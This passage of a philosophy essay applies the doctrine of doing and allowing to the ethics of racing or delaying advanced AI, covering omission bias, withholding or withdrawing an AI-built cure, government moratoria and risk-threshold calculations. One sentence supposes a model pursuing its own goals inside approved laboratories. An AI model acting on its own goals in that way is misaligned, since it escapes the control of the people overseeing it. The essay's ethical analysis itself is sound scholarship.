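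MacAskill and Mogensen offer the argument as a *reductio*. Its conclusion, that people should sit still until they starve, is absurd, so some premise must be false. They suspect the doctrine of doing and allowing and the claim that reasons against harming are stronger than reasons to benefit. Rejecting either premise would seriously weaken the argument against racing.

Defenders of the doctrine have several replies, and MacAskill and Mogensen answer each.

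- *Unforeseeable effects don't count.* James Lenman holds this view. They reply that no sensible line separates foreseeable effects from unforeseeable ones, and use the button that might kill a million people against a fixed threshold.
- *Other people's choices intervene.* The crash is the fault of some future driver. But an arms dealer who sells weapons to a murderous dictator also harms people through somebody else's choices, and we don't think that excuses the sale.
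- *The causal chain is too tangled.* On Woollard's account, every link between an act and a harm has to meet certain conditions, and in so long a chain some link will probably fail. They imagine a stage magician's box that contains millions of unknown mechanisms. If you press the button and a member of the audience dies, you have done harm, however tangled the machinery.
- *Nobody's prospects get worse.* For any given person, the drive is as likely to help as to hurt. They compare a town that buys an ambulance whose computer will run over a pedestrian whenever this saves more patients. Everyone's chances of survival might improve, but they think the town may not use it.
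- *Sitting still can also do harm.* If an earthquake throws you on top of someone who can't breathe under your weight, you can't simply lie there. They accept this, but regard the case as unusual, and think that whatever the doctrine required instead would be nearly as bad as paralysis.

Their own solution is to accept a very demanding duty to benefit people, focused on the distant future. Few deontologists will welcome this, since many value their view partly because it is less demanding.

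The most promising reply seems to be that the drive for milk prevents about as many deaths as it causes. Tenenbaum describes a similar case without this symmetry. A virus in your car will escape if you drive to the shops and is virtually certain to kill one person somewhere in the world, though each person's chance of being the victim is about one in seven billion. Driving would clearly be wrong. The drive for milk is also likely to lead to someone's death, and the obvious difference is the symmetry. But anyone who relies on this difference concedes that lives saved can sometimes offset lives taken, and a developer who hopes to cure cancer will argue that the same is true of the lives a cure would save.

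A deontologist can refuse to treat developing AI like driving to buy milk. Nobody can name how the drive would kill someone, and no precaution would make it safer. With AI, developers can describe how a catastrophe might happen and take steps to prevent it. One might say that the duty not to harm people includes taking care only against dangers one has some particular reason to expect. Some cases would still be vague, but racing to develop AI isn't one of them.

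The paralysis argument would not favour racing even if it were sound. Passing a law against advanced AI changes who is born just as surely as building the AI does, so a strict duty against risking harm would forbid both, along with everyday acts like leaving home. Someone who gives up the doctrine because of this *reductio* would return to comparing expected deaths with *w* at 1. By the table above, that comparison still rules out racing whenever a year's delay would lower the risk by more than 0.76 points.

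### Vaccines and omission bias

Psychologists have a less flattering explanation of why people find doing harm worse than allowing it. Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, describe *omission bias*, a habit of preferring harmful omissions to less harmful acts. They think people learn to judge harmful acts more harshly, which usually works because those who actively harm others tend to have worse intentions, and then apply the same rule where intentions make no difference.

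Ritov and Baron asked 20 subjects to imagine a flu epidemic that would kill 10 out of every 10,000 young children. A vaccine would prevent the flu but might itself kill some children. The subjects marked the highest death rate from the vaccine at which they would vaccinate their own one-year-old, and at which they would support a law requiring vaccination. Someone who cared only about the child's survival would accept any rate below 10 in 10,000. The researchers then varied the story.

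| What subjects were told | Highest rate accepted for own child (mean, per 10,000) | Highest rate accepted for a law (mean, per 10,000) |
|---|---|---|
| The vaccine's side effects may kill | 5.46 | 5.75 |
| The vaccine has no side effects, but sometimes fails to stop the flu | 7.13 | 6.83 |
| Only 100 in 10,000 children are susceptible to fatal side effects, and no test is available | 4.35 | 4.63 |

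On average, then, subjects deciding for their own child treated a death from side effects as about 1.8 times as bad as a death from flu, which is a low value for *w*. Even this figure overstates the role of doing harm. When the vaccine killed nobody and merely failed to protect some children, subjects still wanted a rate of 7.13 instead of 10, so part of their reluctance had another source. The drop from 7.13 to 5.46 implies a weight for doing harm of only about 1.3.

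In a later experiment with 40 subjects, Ritov and Baron asked how deadly the flu would have to be to justify a vaccine with a given death rate. For a vaccine that killed 10 in 100,000 children, the mean answer was 2,584 deaths from flu, which would put *w* at around 260. For a vaccine that killed 1,000, the mean was 10,693, which would put *w* a little under 11. A few extreme answers can raise a mean considerably, but a weight that varies from 2 to 260 with the wording of the question doesn't look like a stable moral conviction. Ritov and Baron say that most of their subjects showed no bias, and that a substantial minority is enough to affect public policy.

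Their finding about susceptible children held up in their follow-up experiments. Connolly and Reb, in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions: Where's the "omission"? Where's the "bias"?*, note that several studies have reported reluctance to vaccinate among parents, even where the balance of risks clearly favours the vaccine, but they dispute its interpretation as omission bias. Asch, Baron and colleagues, in *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination*, tested the hypothesis on parents' actual decisions about whooping cough vaccination instead of imaginary epidemics. They surveyed 200 subscribers to a magazine that had printed articles on both sides.

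Ritov and Baron go further than calling the reluctance a bias. They think that if you must choose between killing five people and letting ten die, and chance alone decides who the victims are, you ought to kill the five. Each person is twice as likely to die if you do nothing, so everyone would want you to act. Ritov and Baron complain that philosophers who resist this conclusion rely on intuitions about cases, when the dispute is about whether to trust those intuitions.

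A deontologist can accept the vaccine and still condemn Foot's hospital. A parent who vaccinates puts a child at risk for that child's own sake, whereas the hospital kills a patient who did not need the gas in order to save five others. Quinn gave more weight to harm that people do because he thought nobody's body should be at the disposal of others, and a vaccine that improves a child's own chances hardly violates that principle. The experiments suggest that some people apply the intuition even where this justification does not hold, but they did not test a case like the hospital's, where it does.

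People may also be wary of AI because they lack information about it. Subjects were less willing to use the vaccine when told that some unidentified children were vulnerable to it, although the overall death rate was the same. When Ritov and Baron added that the danger came from a chemical in the child's body, the death rate that subjects would accept fell again, to about 3. They explain that people want to find out more before they act, which is usually sensible, but still want to when nothing more can be found out. Some of the opposition to racing may have the same cause, since much of what people would like to know about advanced AI is unknown. But the parents in the experiment could not test their child, whereas researchers can test AI systems, and a delay would give them time to do it.

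## Not inventing, holding back and withdrawing a cure

According to Premise 2, delay only fails to provide a cure, but a company can keep a cure from patients in very different ways. Suppose a company could build an AI system that could design a drug for almost any tumour. It might never build the system, it might build it and keep it on its own computers, or it might sell it to hospitals for two years and then shut it down. The same patient could die of the same tumour in each case, but shutting the system down looks much more like killing her than never building it does.

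The amount of risk a delay must remove to be justified depends on whether the delay counts as doing harm or only allowing it. Suppose that harm people do counts ten times as much as harm they allow. If a one-year delay only allows 62 million deaths, it is worthwhile when it removes more than 0.076 percentage points of catastrophic risk. If the delay counts as doing harm, those deaths would also count ten times over. The weights would then cancel and the threshold would rise to 0.76 points, the same as for a consequentialist, so premise 3 would not help opponents of racing.

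### A cure that nobody has built

Foot, Quinn and Kamm would all say that a company that never builds the system at most allows the patient to die. Some critics of the doctrine of doing and allowing agree. In *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid* (2005), Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue that the difference between killing and letting die doesn't matter morally, but they still try to define it. On their definition, you let something happen only if it would have happened even if you had made no decision about it. A company that considers a cancer project and rejects it leaves the patient where she would be if nobody there had thought of the project.

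Persson and Savulescu also hold that you let an outcome happen only if you know you could prevent it. Nobody knows whether a company's next model would find a cure for cancer, so a company that declines to train it may not even let the patient die in their sense. It has only passed up a chance of saving her, and a developer who races likewise only risks killing her.

The company has not necessarily killed the patient, even if he would have lived had nobody founded it. For example, the researchers it hired might otherwise have found the cure somewhere else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case from Shelly Kagan. When a king dies, his elder son takes the throne. The younger son spends his own share of the money, asks his brother to feed him, and starves when his brother refuses. Without an elder brother, he would have been king and had plenty to eat, yet his brother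 has clearly only let him die, not killed him. The same is true of the company, unless it hired the researchers to stop them from finding a cure at a rival company.

### Anscombe's unused drug

Suppose the company has built the system and it works, but nobody outside the company may use it. This resembles a case in Elizabeth Anscombe's reply to Foot, *Who Is Wronged?* (1967). Anscombe thought that Foot's doctor would wrong nobody by giving the whole scarce dose to one patient instead of five, because none of the five could say that the doctor owed him the drug. Otsuka lists her with John Taurek among philosophers who reject a duty to save the greater number.

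But Anscombe thought that a doctor who gave the drug to nobody would wrong everyone who needed it, because it "was there, ready to supply human need". A company that leaves a cure unused is in much the same position. It can't excuse itself by saying that it owed the cure to no patient in particular, since the doctor could say that too.

The company may have less of an excuse than the doctor, even if it helps some people. The doctor has none of the drug left after giving it away. Software doesn't run out, although computing time can be scarce. A company that lets ten hospitals use its system therefore needs some other reason to turn away an eleventh.

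Anscombe's argument concerns who has a complaint, and a person can have one even if nobody harmed them. The patients in her example still die of their illness, and the doctor breaks a positive duty by not treating them. So she gives no reason to reject premise 2 for a company that holds back a cure. But her argument makes it harder to dismiss the positive duty as optional charity.

It matters that the drug was ready to use. Suppose the doctor leaves the bottle sealed because opening it might release a deadly virus into the hospital. The patients could hardly complain that he didn't use it. A company that holds back its system because it might help terrorists, or because nobody knows whether it will follow instructions, can compare itself with this doctor. A company waiting for a better price is more like a doctor who leaves a safe drug on the shelf.

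The reasons for helping some people and not others also matter. In a letter to a philosophy journal, Charles Fried agreed with Anscombe that some reasons for choosing whom to save are bad, such as one group being richer. Parfit made a related point in his reply, *Correspondence* (1979). If he could save either Fried's life or Fried's umbrella, in each case only at a heroic sacrifice, nobody could criticise him for saving neither, but they could criticise him for saving the umbrella. Similarly, a company might have no duty to run a ruinously expensive system for anyone, yet act wrongly if it ran the system for advertisers and refused hospitals.

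Anscombe's complaint is much weaker when nobody has invented the cure, because then there was no cure to give. A patient could point to the money, chips and researchers that might have produced one, but those could also have gone to vaccines or famine relief. If everything that might meet a need counts as available to meet it, the complaint implies a duty to do as much good as possible. Anscombe would hardly accept that, since she denies that we must save five people rather than one.

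Patients could still have a complaint about an uninvented cure if somebody had promised to look for it. *Taurek's Three Arguments*, a set of university course notes, explains that a contract, or a relationship like that between doctor and patient, can give someone a right to help, so refusing them is unjust as well as uncharitable. A charity that raised money for cancer research and spent it on offices would wrong its donors, and perhaps the patients too.

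### What safety tests may cost

People also die while a cure is held back for testing. Suppose the system would save 1,000 people a day and testing it takes 90 days. Then 90,000 people die whom it would have saved. With 8.2 billion people alive, a chance of about one in 91,000 that the system kills everyone would cause as many deaths on average. If doing harm counts ten times as much as allowing it, a chance of about one in 910,000 is enough to balance the deaths from waiting.

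The tests can be worthwhile even if they are not very likely to avert a catastrophe, but only if they could reveal a danger. No 90-day trial could distinguish a system with a one-in-91,000 chance of catastrophe from one with no chance, and a company that keeps running tests that could not change its decision leaves patients to die for nothing. The case for waiting is much stronger when the company fears a larger danger that its tests might detect.

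Even when waiting only allows harm, the company may owe patients a lot. Blair (2015), in *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm*, explains that Woollard combines the doctrine with two demanding duties. People who are personally involved in an emergency must make large one-off sacrifices for strangers, such as breaking an arm to save a drowning child. People must also make smaller, regular contributions toward meeting continuing needs like poverty. Cancer is a continuing need, but a company that already has the cure might be able to meet much of it for little more than the cost of electricity, so on Woollard's view it may have to share the cure.

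### McMahan on withdrawing aid

Once hospitals are using the system, the company can take it away only by acting. Foot seems to treat every removal of a barrier to harm as allowing harm, while Quinn seems to treat every removal as doing harm. McMahan (1993) uses pairs of cases in *Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawing Aid* to argue that both views are wrong.

*The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* describes one pair of cases, in which a person jumps from a burning building towards a net that a firefighter has just set up. If the person's enemy drags the net away, he kills the jumper. If the firefighter moves it to save two people who are jumping from another building, McMahan thinks she only lets the first jumper die. In the other pair, someone unplugs a patient's respirator. An enemy who sneaks into the hospital to do this kills the patient, but a doctor who does it with official approval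 lets the patient die.

McMahan also discusses a boy who stops a leak in a dyke with his finger. After hours without help, the boy is bored and hungry, so he pulls out his finger and goes home. The dyke bursts and floods the town. He has behaved badly, but McMahan thinks he has let people drown rather than killed them, because he was providing the protection himself and had to stay there for it to continue. It would be different if he had mended the dyke and come back a year later to break the repair, because by then the town would have been safe without him.

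Under McMahan's rule, someone who withdraws aid merely allows harm if they provided the aid and the aid either requires more from them or has not yet begun to work. Otherwise they do harm. The table applies the rule to his cases and to two ways of ending an AI service.

| Case | Did the person or company provide the aid? | Was it already working? | Did it need more from the provider? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
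| The boy takes his finger out of the dyke | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allows harm |
| The firefighter moves her net before the jumper lands | Yes | No | No | Allows harm |
| An enemy takes the firefighter's net | No | No | No | Does harm |
| An enemy pulls the plug on a respirator | No | Yes | Yes | Does harm |
| A company shuts down an AI service on its own computers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allows harm |
| A company disables a copy that a hospital runs on its own computers | Yes | Yes | No | Does harm |

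McMahan does not require the provider to keep doing anything. According to Persson and Savulescu, he thinks it is enough that a machine "draws continuously on the provider's resources and exacts opportunity costs from him". On this view, a company that runs a fully automatic AI service is still providing something, because the service uses chips and electricity that the company could use for something else. A hospital's own copy uses only the hospital's chips and electricity.

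A company that announces a free release and cancels it the night before would also merely allow harm. In another of McMahan's cases, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, your accountant misunderstands you and is about to give 10% of your income to a starving village. You phone him to stop the payment. The villagers die, but you have not killed them, because the money was yours and had not yet helped anyone.

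Whether withdrawing a cure counts as killing or letting die can depend on who orders it. McMahan allows one person to act on another's behalf, so the doctor can pull the plug without killing anyone. Similarly, an engineer who shuts the service down on the company's instructions lets patients die, while a hacker who does the same thing kills them.

### Patients who have come to depend on the service

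McMahan's rule applies only if the person who withdraws the aid did not cause the need for it, a qualification that Persson and Savulescu quote from the 1993 paper. If hospitals dismissed their cancer specialists because the AI service was cheaper, some of their patients need the service partly because the company sold it.

In later work, McMahan considers a case in which you infect a man with a deadly disease, keep him alive by connecting him to your own body, and then disconnect yourself. He thinks that disconnecting yourself, taken alone, is only letting the man die, but that it makes your earlier act of infecting him a killing. Similarly, a company that made hospitals dependent on its service and then shut it down might be killing patients through the two acts together. This applies only to patients whom the specialists could have saved, since someone with a tumour that no human doctor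 could treat needed the AI all along. Selling a useful service is also far more innocent than infecting someone, and the hospitals chose to dismiss their staff.

Shutting down a service can also kill people more directly. In Persson and Savulescu's example, a machine gives a dying patient a drug to which his body has fully adapted. If someone switches off the machine, he dies of shock rather than of his disease. They think whoever switches it off kills him, because this creates a new cause of death. An AI service that adjusted patients' doses minute by minute could pose the same danger. If it stopped suddenly and a pump kept running at the last setting, the patient might die of an overdose. The company would then have done harm, even though it had provided the service and owned the computers. It could avoid this by giving hospitals time to switch to an alternative.

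Courts and doctors have long had to decide whether withdrawing treatment kills a patient or lets him die. In 1993, British judges authorised doctors to remove a feeding tube from Tony Bland, who was in a persistent vegetative state, and treated this as letting him die. Persson and Savulescu think that removing the tube causes his death, though they accept that doctors let a patient die if they fail to hang up a new bag of food when the old one runs out. On that view, a company kills patients if it cuts off the service halfway through a contract, but only lets them die if it allows the contract to expire.

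American medical practice is closer to the judges' position. *Ethical and Legal Concerns Associated With Withdrawing Mechanical Circulatory Support*, a paper on machines that support a failing heart, attributes the death to the underlying disease when doctors stop treatment at the patient's request. This does little to excuse an AI company that withdraws a cure, since its patients would want the treatment to continue.

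Persson and Savulescu think it absurd that one could be forbidden to withdraw aid that one was permitted never to give, so they don't conclude that pulling the plug is wrong. If they are mistaken, a company that feared it might one day have to shut down a dangerous system would have an incentive never to offer it to hospitals, and patients would lose even the two years of treatment. But permission to withdraw aid can't be unlimited, because hospitals plan around what companies promise them.

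### Who owns the cure

Persson and Savulescu mainly object that McMahan's rule relies on ownership. The boy may leave because the finger is his, and the company may shut down its service because the computers are "resources that properly belong to the Provider". But what properly belongs to people is a moral question, and Persson and Savulescu suspect that McMahan calls some withdrawals letting die because he already thinks they are permissible. If so, an opponent of racing can't use his rule to show that delay is easier to justify *because* it only allows harm, since that argument would be circular.

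Woollard accepts that ownership matters and tries to show why. She imagines that you move a net from under a falling stranger to save your wife, Violet. If the net is yours, you have refused to let the stranger use it, which she thinks you may do. If it is the stranger's, your motive is the same, but she thinks you have harmed him, which you may not do even to save Violet. But she also notes that many people would call it murder if you took away your own net merely to protect its expensive frame from the heat. They might feel the same about a company that shut down a medical service to save on electricity.

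On Woollard's view, as Blair explains it, you do harm by removing a barrier if it belongs to the victim or the victim has a claim to it that does not rest on need. Dying patients therefore do not own an AI system just because they will die without it. They might have a claim if they had paid for the system or the company had promised it to them.

Woollard also thinks the absence of something can belong to a harmful sequence if people normally take its presence for granted, which is why someone who sucks the oxygen out of a room kills the people inside. By the same reasoning, a company might do harm by shutting off a medical service that had become as dependable as running water. Blair objects that this gives people's expectations too much weight. In one of Woollard's cases, a woman removes her car's brake cable and a thief dies in a crash. If removing brake cables became common in her neighbourhood,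 she would apparently only have allowed his death. Likewise, an AI company could make its shutdowns more likely to count as merely allowing harm by having frequent outages.

Other philosophers put withdrawals into a separate category. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Timothy Hall calls them "denials of resources". He thinks their morality depends largely on who has a right to the resource, and that the relevant rights, unlike the right not to be killed, do not exist before politics. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland think people must sacrifice more to avoid enabling harm than to avoid allowing it, but less than to avoid doing it. On their view, a company might need a better reason to shut down its service than to never launch it, but not as good a reason as it would need to kill someone.

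### Public money and patents

If Hall is right, it matters how society divides up rights to technology. Suppose a government pays half the cost of building the system under a contract that lets public hospitals use it. Their patients then have a claim that does not rest on need, and withholding the system begins to look like taking a stranger's own net. Without such a term, the funding alone does little to establish a claim, just as a haulage company does not owe everybody free deliveries because taxpayers built the roads.

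A patient whose country publicly funded the system might have a claim to it, while a patient with the same tumour in a poorer country would not. If such claims determine whether a company does harm, then by refusing to provide the cure it harms the first patient but merely allows the second to die. Perhaps that is acceptable if both patients can complain that a cure went unused and the first can also complain that an agreement was broken. It is harder to accept that only the first can complain of being harmed.

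Ownership rules can themselves be unjust, and the philosopher Thomas Pogge argues roughly this about drug patents. A patent stops other firms from making a drug without the owner's permission, so the owner can charge far more than the drug costs to produce. Pogge holds that governments that impose such rules on poor countries harm patients there, because other manufacturers would otherwise sell them cheap copies. In his view, those governments violate a negative duty rather than just failing to be generous.

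Pogge responds to the objection that patients have lost nothing because, without patents, nobody would have developed the drug. He argues that patents are not the only way to pay for research. Governments could instead reward companies according to how much their drugs improve people's health, and let anyone manufacture them.

Pogge's argument does not apply to a company that simply keeps its AI system secret, since other developers remain free to build their own. It applies better to a drug that the system designed and the company then patented, because the law then stops others from helping. The argument also undermines a defence of premise 2 based on the company's ownership of the cure. If the rules that give the company ownership are unjust, its legal title does not show that patients have no claim.

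McMahan himself warns in his abstract that once we understand why the distinction between killing and letting die appeals to us, the intuitions behind it may seem less well grounded than we would like. Near the end, he asks whether how someone acts on one occasion could really matter more than the whole of a life they might have saved. It seems even stranger that the answer could depend on who owns the computers.

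### One model with two sets of safeguards

A company can hold back part of what a model can do and release the rest. In November 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names, as it explained in its announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity. Organisations in biomedical research or cybersecurity can apply to use Mythos, which is less restricted.

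Anthropic is therefore withholding some of the model's help with biology from anyone it has not approved. The public can still use the model, and Anthropic is not holding back a finished cure. The restriction affects people who might want to make a biological weapon, but also a small laboratory that has not applied for approval, or a patient researching her own rare disease. The obvious reason for it is that knowing how pathogens work can help people make them as well as treat the diseases they cause.

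If somebody dies because an unapproved researcher could not get the model's help, Anthropic has at most allowed the death, because it never gave her that help and so did not take it away. The model also isn't sitting unused, like the drug in Anscombe's example. But Anthropic can't tell the researcher that the model has run out, so it has to justify refusing her by the danger of giving her access. This is a good reason if Anthropic can't distinguish her from a terrorist. It is much weaker if a quick check would show that she is harmless, because then people may die each week she waits, and the delay makes nobody safer. Refusing her because her laboratory is too small to be a valuable customer would be one of Fried's bad reasons.

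Removing the safeguards for everybody would be harder to classify as merely allowing harm, because they hold back a danger that would not exist if Anthropic had not made the model. McMahan's rule might seem to treat the removal like the boy's taking his finger out of the dyke, since Anthropic provides the safeguards and has to keep them running, but the boy did not create the danger he was holding back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with a case in which an innocent man stands on a gallows with a noose around his neck, and someone pulls the lever that opens the trapdoor. If the trapdoor belongs to the person who pulls the lever, McMahan's rule may imply that he only allows the man to die. Samuel Rickless replies that no fatal sequence was under way until he pulled it.

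Restricting access in this way reduces the danger from people who would misuse the model. It would protect much less against a model that pursued its own goals, because such a model might be just as dangerous in an approved laboratory.

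## Stopping others from providing a cure

A government that halts AI development blocks aid, meaning that it stops a third party from giving help they would otherwise give. If the government did nothing, somebody else might save the patients. A company that keeps its own cure from patients can at least say that the cure was its own to give, but the government doesn't own the AI and contributes nothing to the cure. Blocking aid therefore fits premise 2 worse than any other form of delay.

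The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, wrote that AI could prevent deaths from causes such as car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire, "if we let it", and that any slowing of AI will cause deaths. He called deaths preventable by "the AI that was prevented from existing" "a form of murder".

Murder usually requires an intention to kill. A politician who votes for a moratorium doesn't want cancer patients to die, and would be delighted if a university cured them the next day. Some legal systems also treat extreme recklessness as murder, but taking a risk is reckless only if it is unjustified, and supporters of a moratorium think that preventing extinction justifies the risk to patients. If recklessness is enough, the charge would fit a developer who foresaw a 5% chance of catastrophe and went ahead anyway at least as well as it fits the politician.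 Fortune (2023) similarly responded to the manifesto by asking about the lives that AI could end.

But if a moratorium harms patients, premise 2 is false of it, even if the harm falls short of murder. Andreessen has a better case for the weaker claim that a moratorium harms patients, because he is talking about AI that someone stopped others from building, not AI that nobody chose to build.

### The surgeon and the scientist

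People debated the weaker claim in the online comments on Bostrom's 2026 paper. Barnett wrote that a pause in AI development would probably do "grave harm" to billions of people alive today, because cures would arrive later. If the harm is death, the pause would have to be long, since two billion deaths take about 32 years at Bostrom's rate. A shorter pause could still leave many more people ill.

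Barnett added that if he got cancer and someone had intervened to stop the development of a cure, that person would have harmed him, whatever they chose to call it. A critic replied that people sue a factory whose carcinogen gave them cancer, but nobody sues a scientist who retired a year before discovering a cure or an agency that refused a grant. Barnett responded with the example of someone who holds a gun to a surgeon's head to stop a lifesaving operation. He thinks the gunman harms the patient, and that a government likewise harms patients if it forcibly stops AI companies from speeding up medicine.

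The critic agreed about the gunman but denied that force made the difference. A surgeon who walks out halfway through an operation also harms the patient, and the patient's family can sue. According to the critic, someone who forces a scientist to retire harms the scientist, but not the people the scientist might have cured.

Each side's analogy matches a moratorium in one respect and fails to match it in another.

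| | The helper has a treatment ready | The helper might find a cure |
|---|---|---|
| The helper chooses to stop | A surgeon walks out of an operation | A scientist retires |
| Someone else makes the helper stop | A gunman stops a surgeon | A government stops an AI company |

Nobody forced the retired scientist to retire, and the surgeon in the gunman case was about to save a particular patient, so neither case is a good test of using force to stop an uncertain cure. Suppose instead that a drug company kidnaps a rival's researcher, who has a 10% chance of curing a cancer, to protect sales of its own inferior treatment. The researcher has the most obvious complaint, but people who die of that cancer would surely have one too, since the company took away a 10% chance of a cure. An opponent of racing can't dismiss their complaint on the grounds that the cure was uncertain, because the catastrophe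 is uncertain too and Premise 1 also counts chances of death.

In answer to the point about lawsuits, Barnett conceded that he couldn't sue policymakers whose regulations led to billions of deaths, but said that what matters is whether the death is a harm we should try to prevent. The concession barely weakens his argument, because whether one can sue depends on many things besides who did the harm. A patient can sue the surgeon who walks out because the surgeon had taken on the case, but American law bars most claims for damages over the government's policy decisions, even disastrous ones.

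The critic then retracted part of the argument, accepting that anyone who dies is harmed but holding that the disease, not the regulator, is responsible. The critic's underlying worry was that calling a moratorium harmful raises its burden of proof, because a policy that does harm needs a stronger justification than one that merely fails to avert it. The critic did not object to saying that more people would die with a moratorium than without one.

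The disease kills the patient, but this is also true when an enemy sneaks into a hospital and unplugs a respirator, so it doesn't settle whether a moratorium does harm or merely allows it. Appealing to causes doesn't help much either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most current theories of causation imply that someone who fails to water a plant causes its death. In that broad sense a moratorium causes deaths from cancer, but so does a researcher's retirement. The encyclopedia reports that Bronner (2018) identifies a narrower sense in which people cause only what they do and not what they allow. But we would have to know whether a moratorium does harm before we could know whether it causes deaths in this narrower sense.

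The critic also said that patients have no right to the results of a scientist's work unless public funds have already paid for that work. That may be so, but people can have a complaint against someone who blocks aid even if they have no right to the aid. A drowning man may have no right to a stranger's help, but he can certainly object if somebody holds the stranger back.

Barnett wrote that it "matters a lot for assigning blame" whether someone blocks progress by force or merely chooses not to pursue it. But he describes his approach as consequentialist, and if only outcomes count, a one-year moratorium is no worse than a year in which every AI company stops voluntarily. He can therefore use the gunman example to argue that a moratorium fails by the standards of people who believe in the doctrine of doing and allowing, but not to explain why he opposes it himself.

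### Between killing and letting die

Several accounts of doing and allowing harm support Barnett about the gunman, and some would classify a moratorium in the same way.

Alan Donagan's test for doing harm, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is to consider what would have happened if the agent had not intervened in the course of nature, perhaps because the agent was asleep. If the regulators had slept through the year, the company would have continued its work and might have saved some patients, so the regulators count as doing harm on this test. Bennett objected with the example of a man who holds his arm still when it is about to jerk in a spasm and press an alarm button. Donagan's test implies that the man keeps the alarm silent, when he seems only to refrain from setting it off. The objection might help a company that halts its own project, but not a government that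 halts the company's project, because the government is restraining someone else.

Kamm's account also counts against the government. On her view, someone we let die loses only life they would have had through our help. A patient under a moratorium loses life they would have had through the company's help, not the regulator's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kamm thinks letting die has a second essential property, that the agent would otherwise suffer interference. Saving a drowning stranger requires something of the rescuer, but leaving an AI company alone requires no effort from a regulator, who only has to live with the same danger as everyone else. A moratorium therefore lacks both properties that make letting someone die easier to justify than killing them.

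Foot counts removing an obstacle to harm as allowing the harm, so the government might say that it merely allows harm when it stops others from providing a cure. But *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* suggests that Foot should make an exception when the obstacle belongs to the victim, because the obstacle would have stopped the harm without "any contribution from the agent" if the agent had not interfered. That reason seems to apply to a third party's rescue as well. If a stranger has set up a net below a burning building, the person falling towards it needs nothing from me, whoever owns the net.

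This is harder to apply to a net that nobody has made yet. A moratorium stops people from producing a cure rather than taking away a working one. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* calls preventing the creation of a barrier a more roundabout way of preventing someone from being saved, and it reports that several philosophers want a third category for such cases. Matthew Hanser, one of them, argued in *Killing, Letting Die and Preventing People from Being Saved* (1999) that preventing a rescue is neither killing nor letting die. The view has appeal because someone who blocks a rescue interferes, as a killer does, but the victim still dies from the illness or from drowning.

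Barry and Øverland's category of enabling harm also lies between doing and allowing. In experiments with Matthew Lindauer, published in 2014, they found that people distinguish enabling from both when they judge how much responsibility someone has to compensate the victim. This suggests that the third category isn't just something philosophers made up, but it doesn't show that people are right to draw the distinction, or that they would apply it to a law that delays a cure nobody has invented yet.

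Enabling seems to require an existing threat, and many people who would benefit from a future cure are still healthy. But *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* notes Rickless's argument that even the old man in Quinn's furnace example was already under threat, because the weather was getting worse and he was vulnerable to cold. Most healthy people are similarly vulnerable to cancer and ageing.

### What the third category does to the numbers

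If a developer's own delay counted as doing harm, the extra weight *w* would apply to both sides and cancel. For a government that restrains private companies, *w* would count only against restraint, because the companies would cause the catastrophe and a government that failed to stop them would only have allowed it.

Suppose that a death from blocking aid counts *e* times as much as a death one allows, where *e* lies somewhere between 1 and *w*. A one-year moratorium leads to *D* deaths and lowers the probability of a catastrophe that kills *N* people by *p*. The government compares *pN* with *eD*, so the moratorium is worthwhile only if

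*p* > *eD* / *N*

With 62 million for *D* and 8.2 billion for *N*, and with *w* at 10, the results are as follows.

| How deaths from the moratorium count | *e* | Risk that a one-year moratorium must remove |
|---|---|---|
| The government allows them | 1 | 0.76 percentage points |
| The government enables them | 3 | 2.3 percentage points |
| The government does harm | 10 | 7.6 percentage points |

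The value of 3 is only an example, since nobody has established how much worse enabling is than allowing. Like the earlier table for developers, this one assumes that AI would otherwise have prevented all 62 million deaths.

Premise 3 supported restraint when a developer was deciding whether to race, but in this calculation it supports leaving the developer alone. At *w* = 10, the developer was obliged to stop if the risk exceeded 0.076 points. If blocking aid is as bad as killing, a government may stop the developer only if the risk is a hundred times as high, or about 7.6 points. This is hard to believe, because it implies that at any level of risk between those limits, racing is wrong but nobody may prevent it.

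Only the deaths belong in this calculation. Barnett also supports accelerating AI because he expects it to bring prosperity and "much greater product variety". A government that makes people wait a year for a better phone does deprive them of something, but it hasn't blocked a rescue.

### An ambulance in a crowd

The calculation goes wrong because it ignores why the government is blocking the aid. Suppose a police officer stops an ambulance from driving through a packed street, so the driver has to take a longer route and the patient dies on the way. The officer has forcibly prevented a rescue, just as the gunman did, but hardly anyone would say she murdered the patient.

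In Foot's Rescue II, a driver may not run over one man to save five others. A passer-by who blocks the road to protect that man can defend herself by pointing this out. The five lose only a rescue that the driver should have abandoned anyway. They can regret this, but they can't complain that the passer-by took away something they were entitled to.

The same defence works for a moratorium if racing is wrong. We can assume this without circularity, even in defending an argument that racing is wrong, because we can settle what developers may do before asking what governments may do. A developer who declines to build merely allows patients to die, so premise 2 is true of the developer's own choice. If the other three premises are also true, the developer ought to hold back. The government then stops only what the developer had no right to do, and *e* no longer matters. At *w* = 10, racing is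 wrong, and the government may stop it, when it adds more than 0.076 percentage points of risk for each year it brings cures forward.

This reply defeats Barnett's analogy only if the danger is large enough. Real ambulances run red lights, which slightly endangers other people, and we want the police to let them through. Suppose an ambulance has a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing a pedestrian, and its patient will die if it stops. Even if killing is 100 times as bad as letting die, the risk to the pedestrian is only as bad as a 1-in-100 chance of letting someone die. An officer who stopped this ambulance would be much more like the gunman.

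Barnett accepts that his case for acceleration "depends in large part on the risk being low". He and his critic therefore disagree less about the ethics of blocking aid than the examples of the gun and the surgeon suggest. Both could condemn an officer who stops an ambulance on an empty road and praise one who stops it when a crowd is in its way. They disagree about how large the risk is, and perhaps about how much weight to give the people exposed to it.

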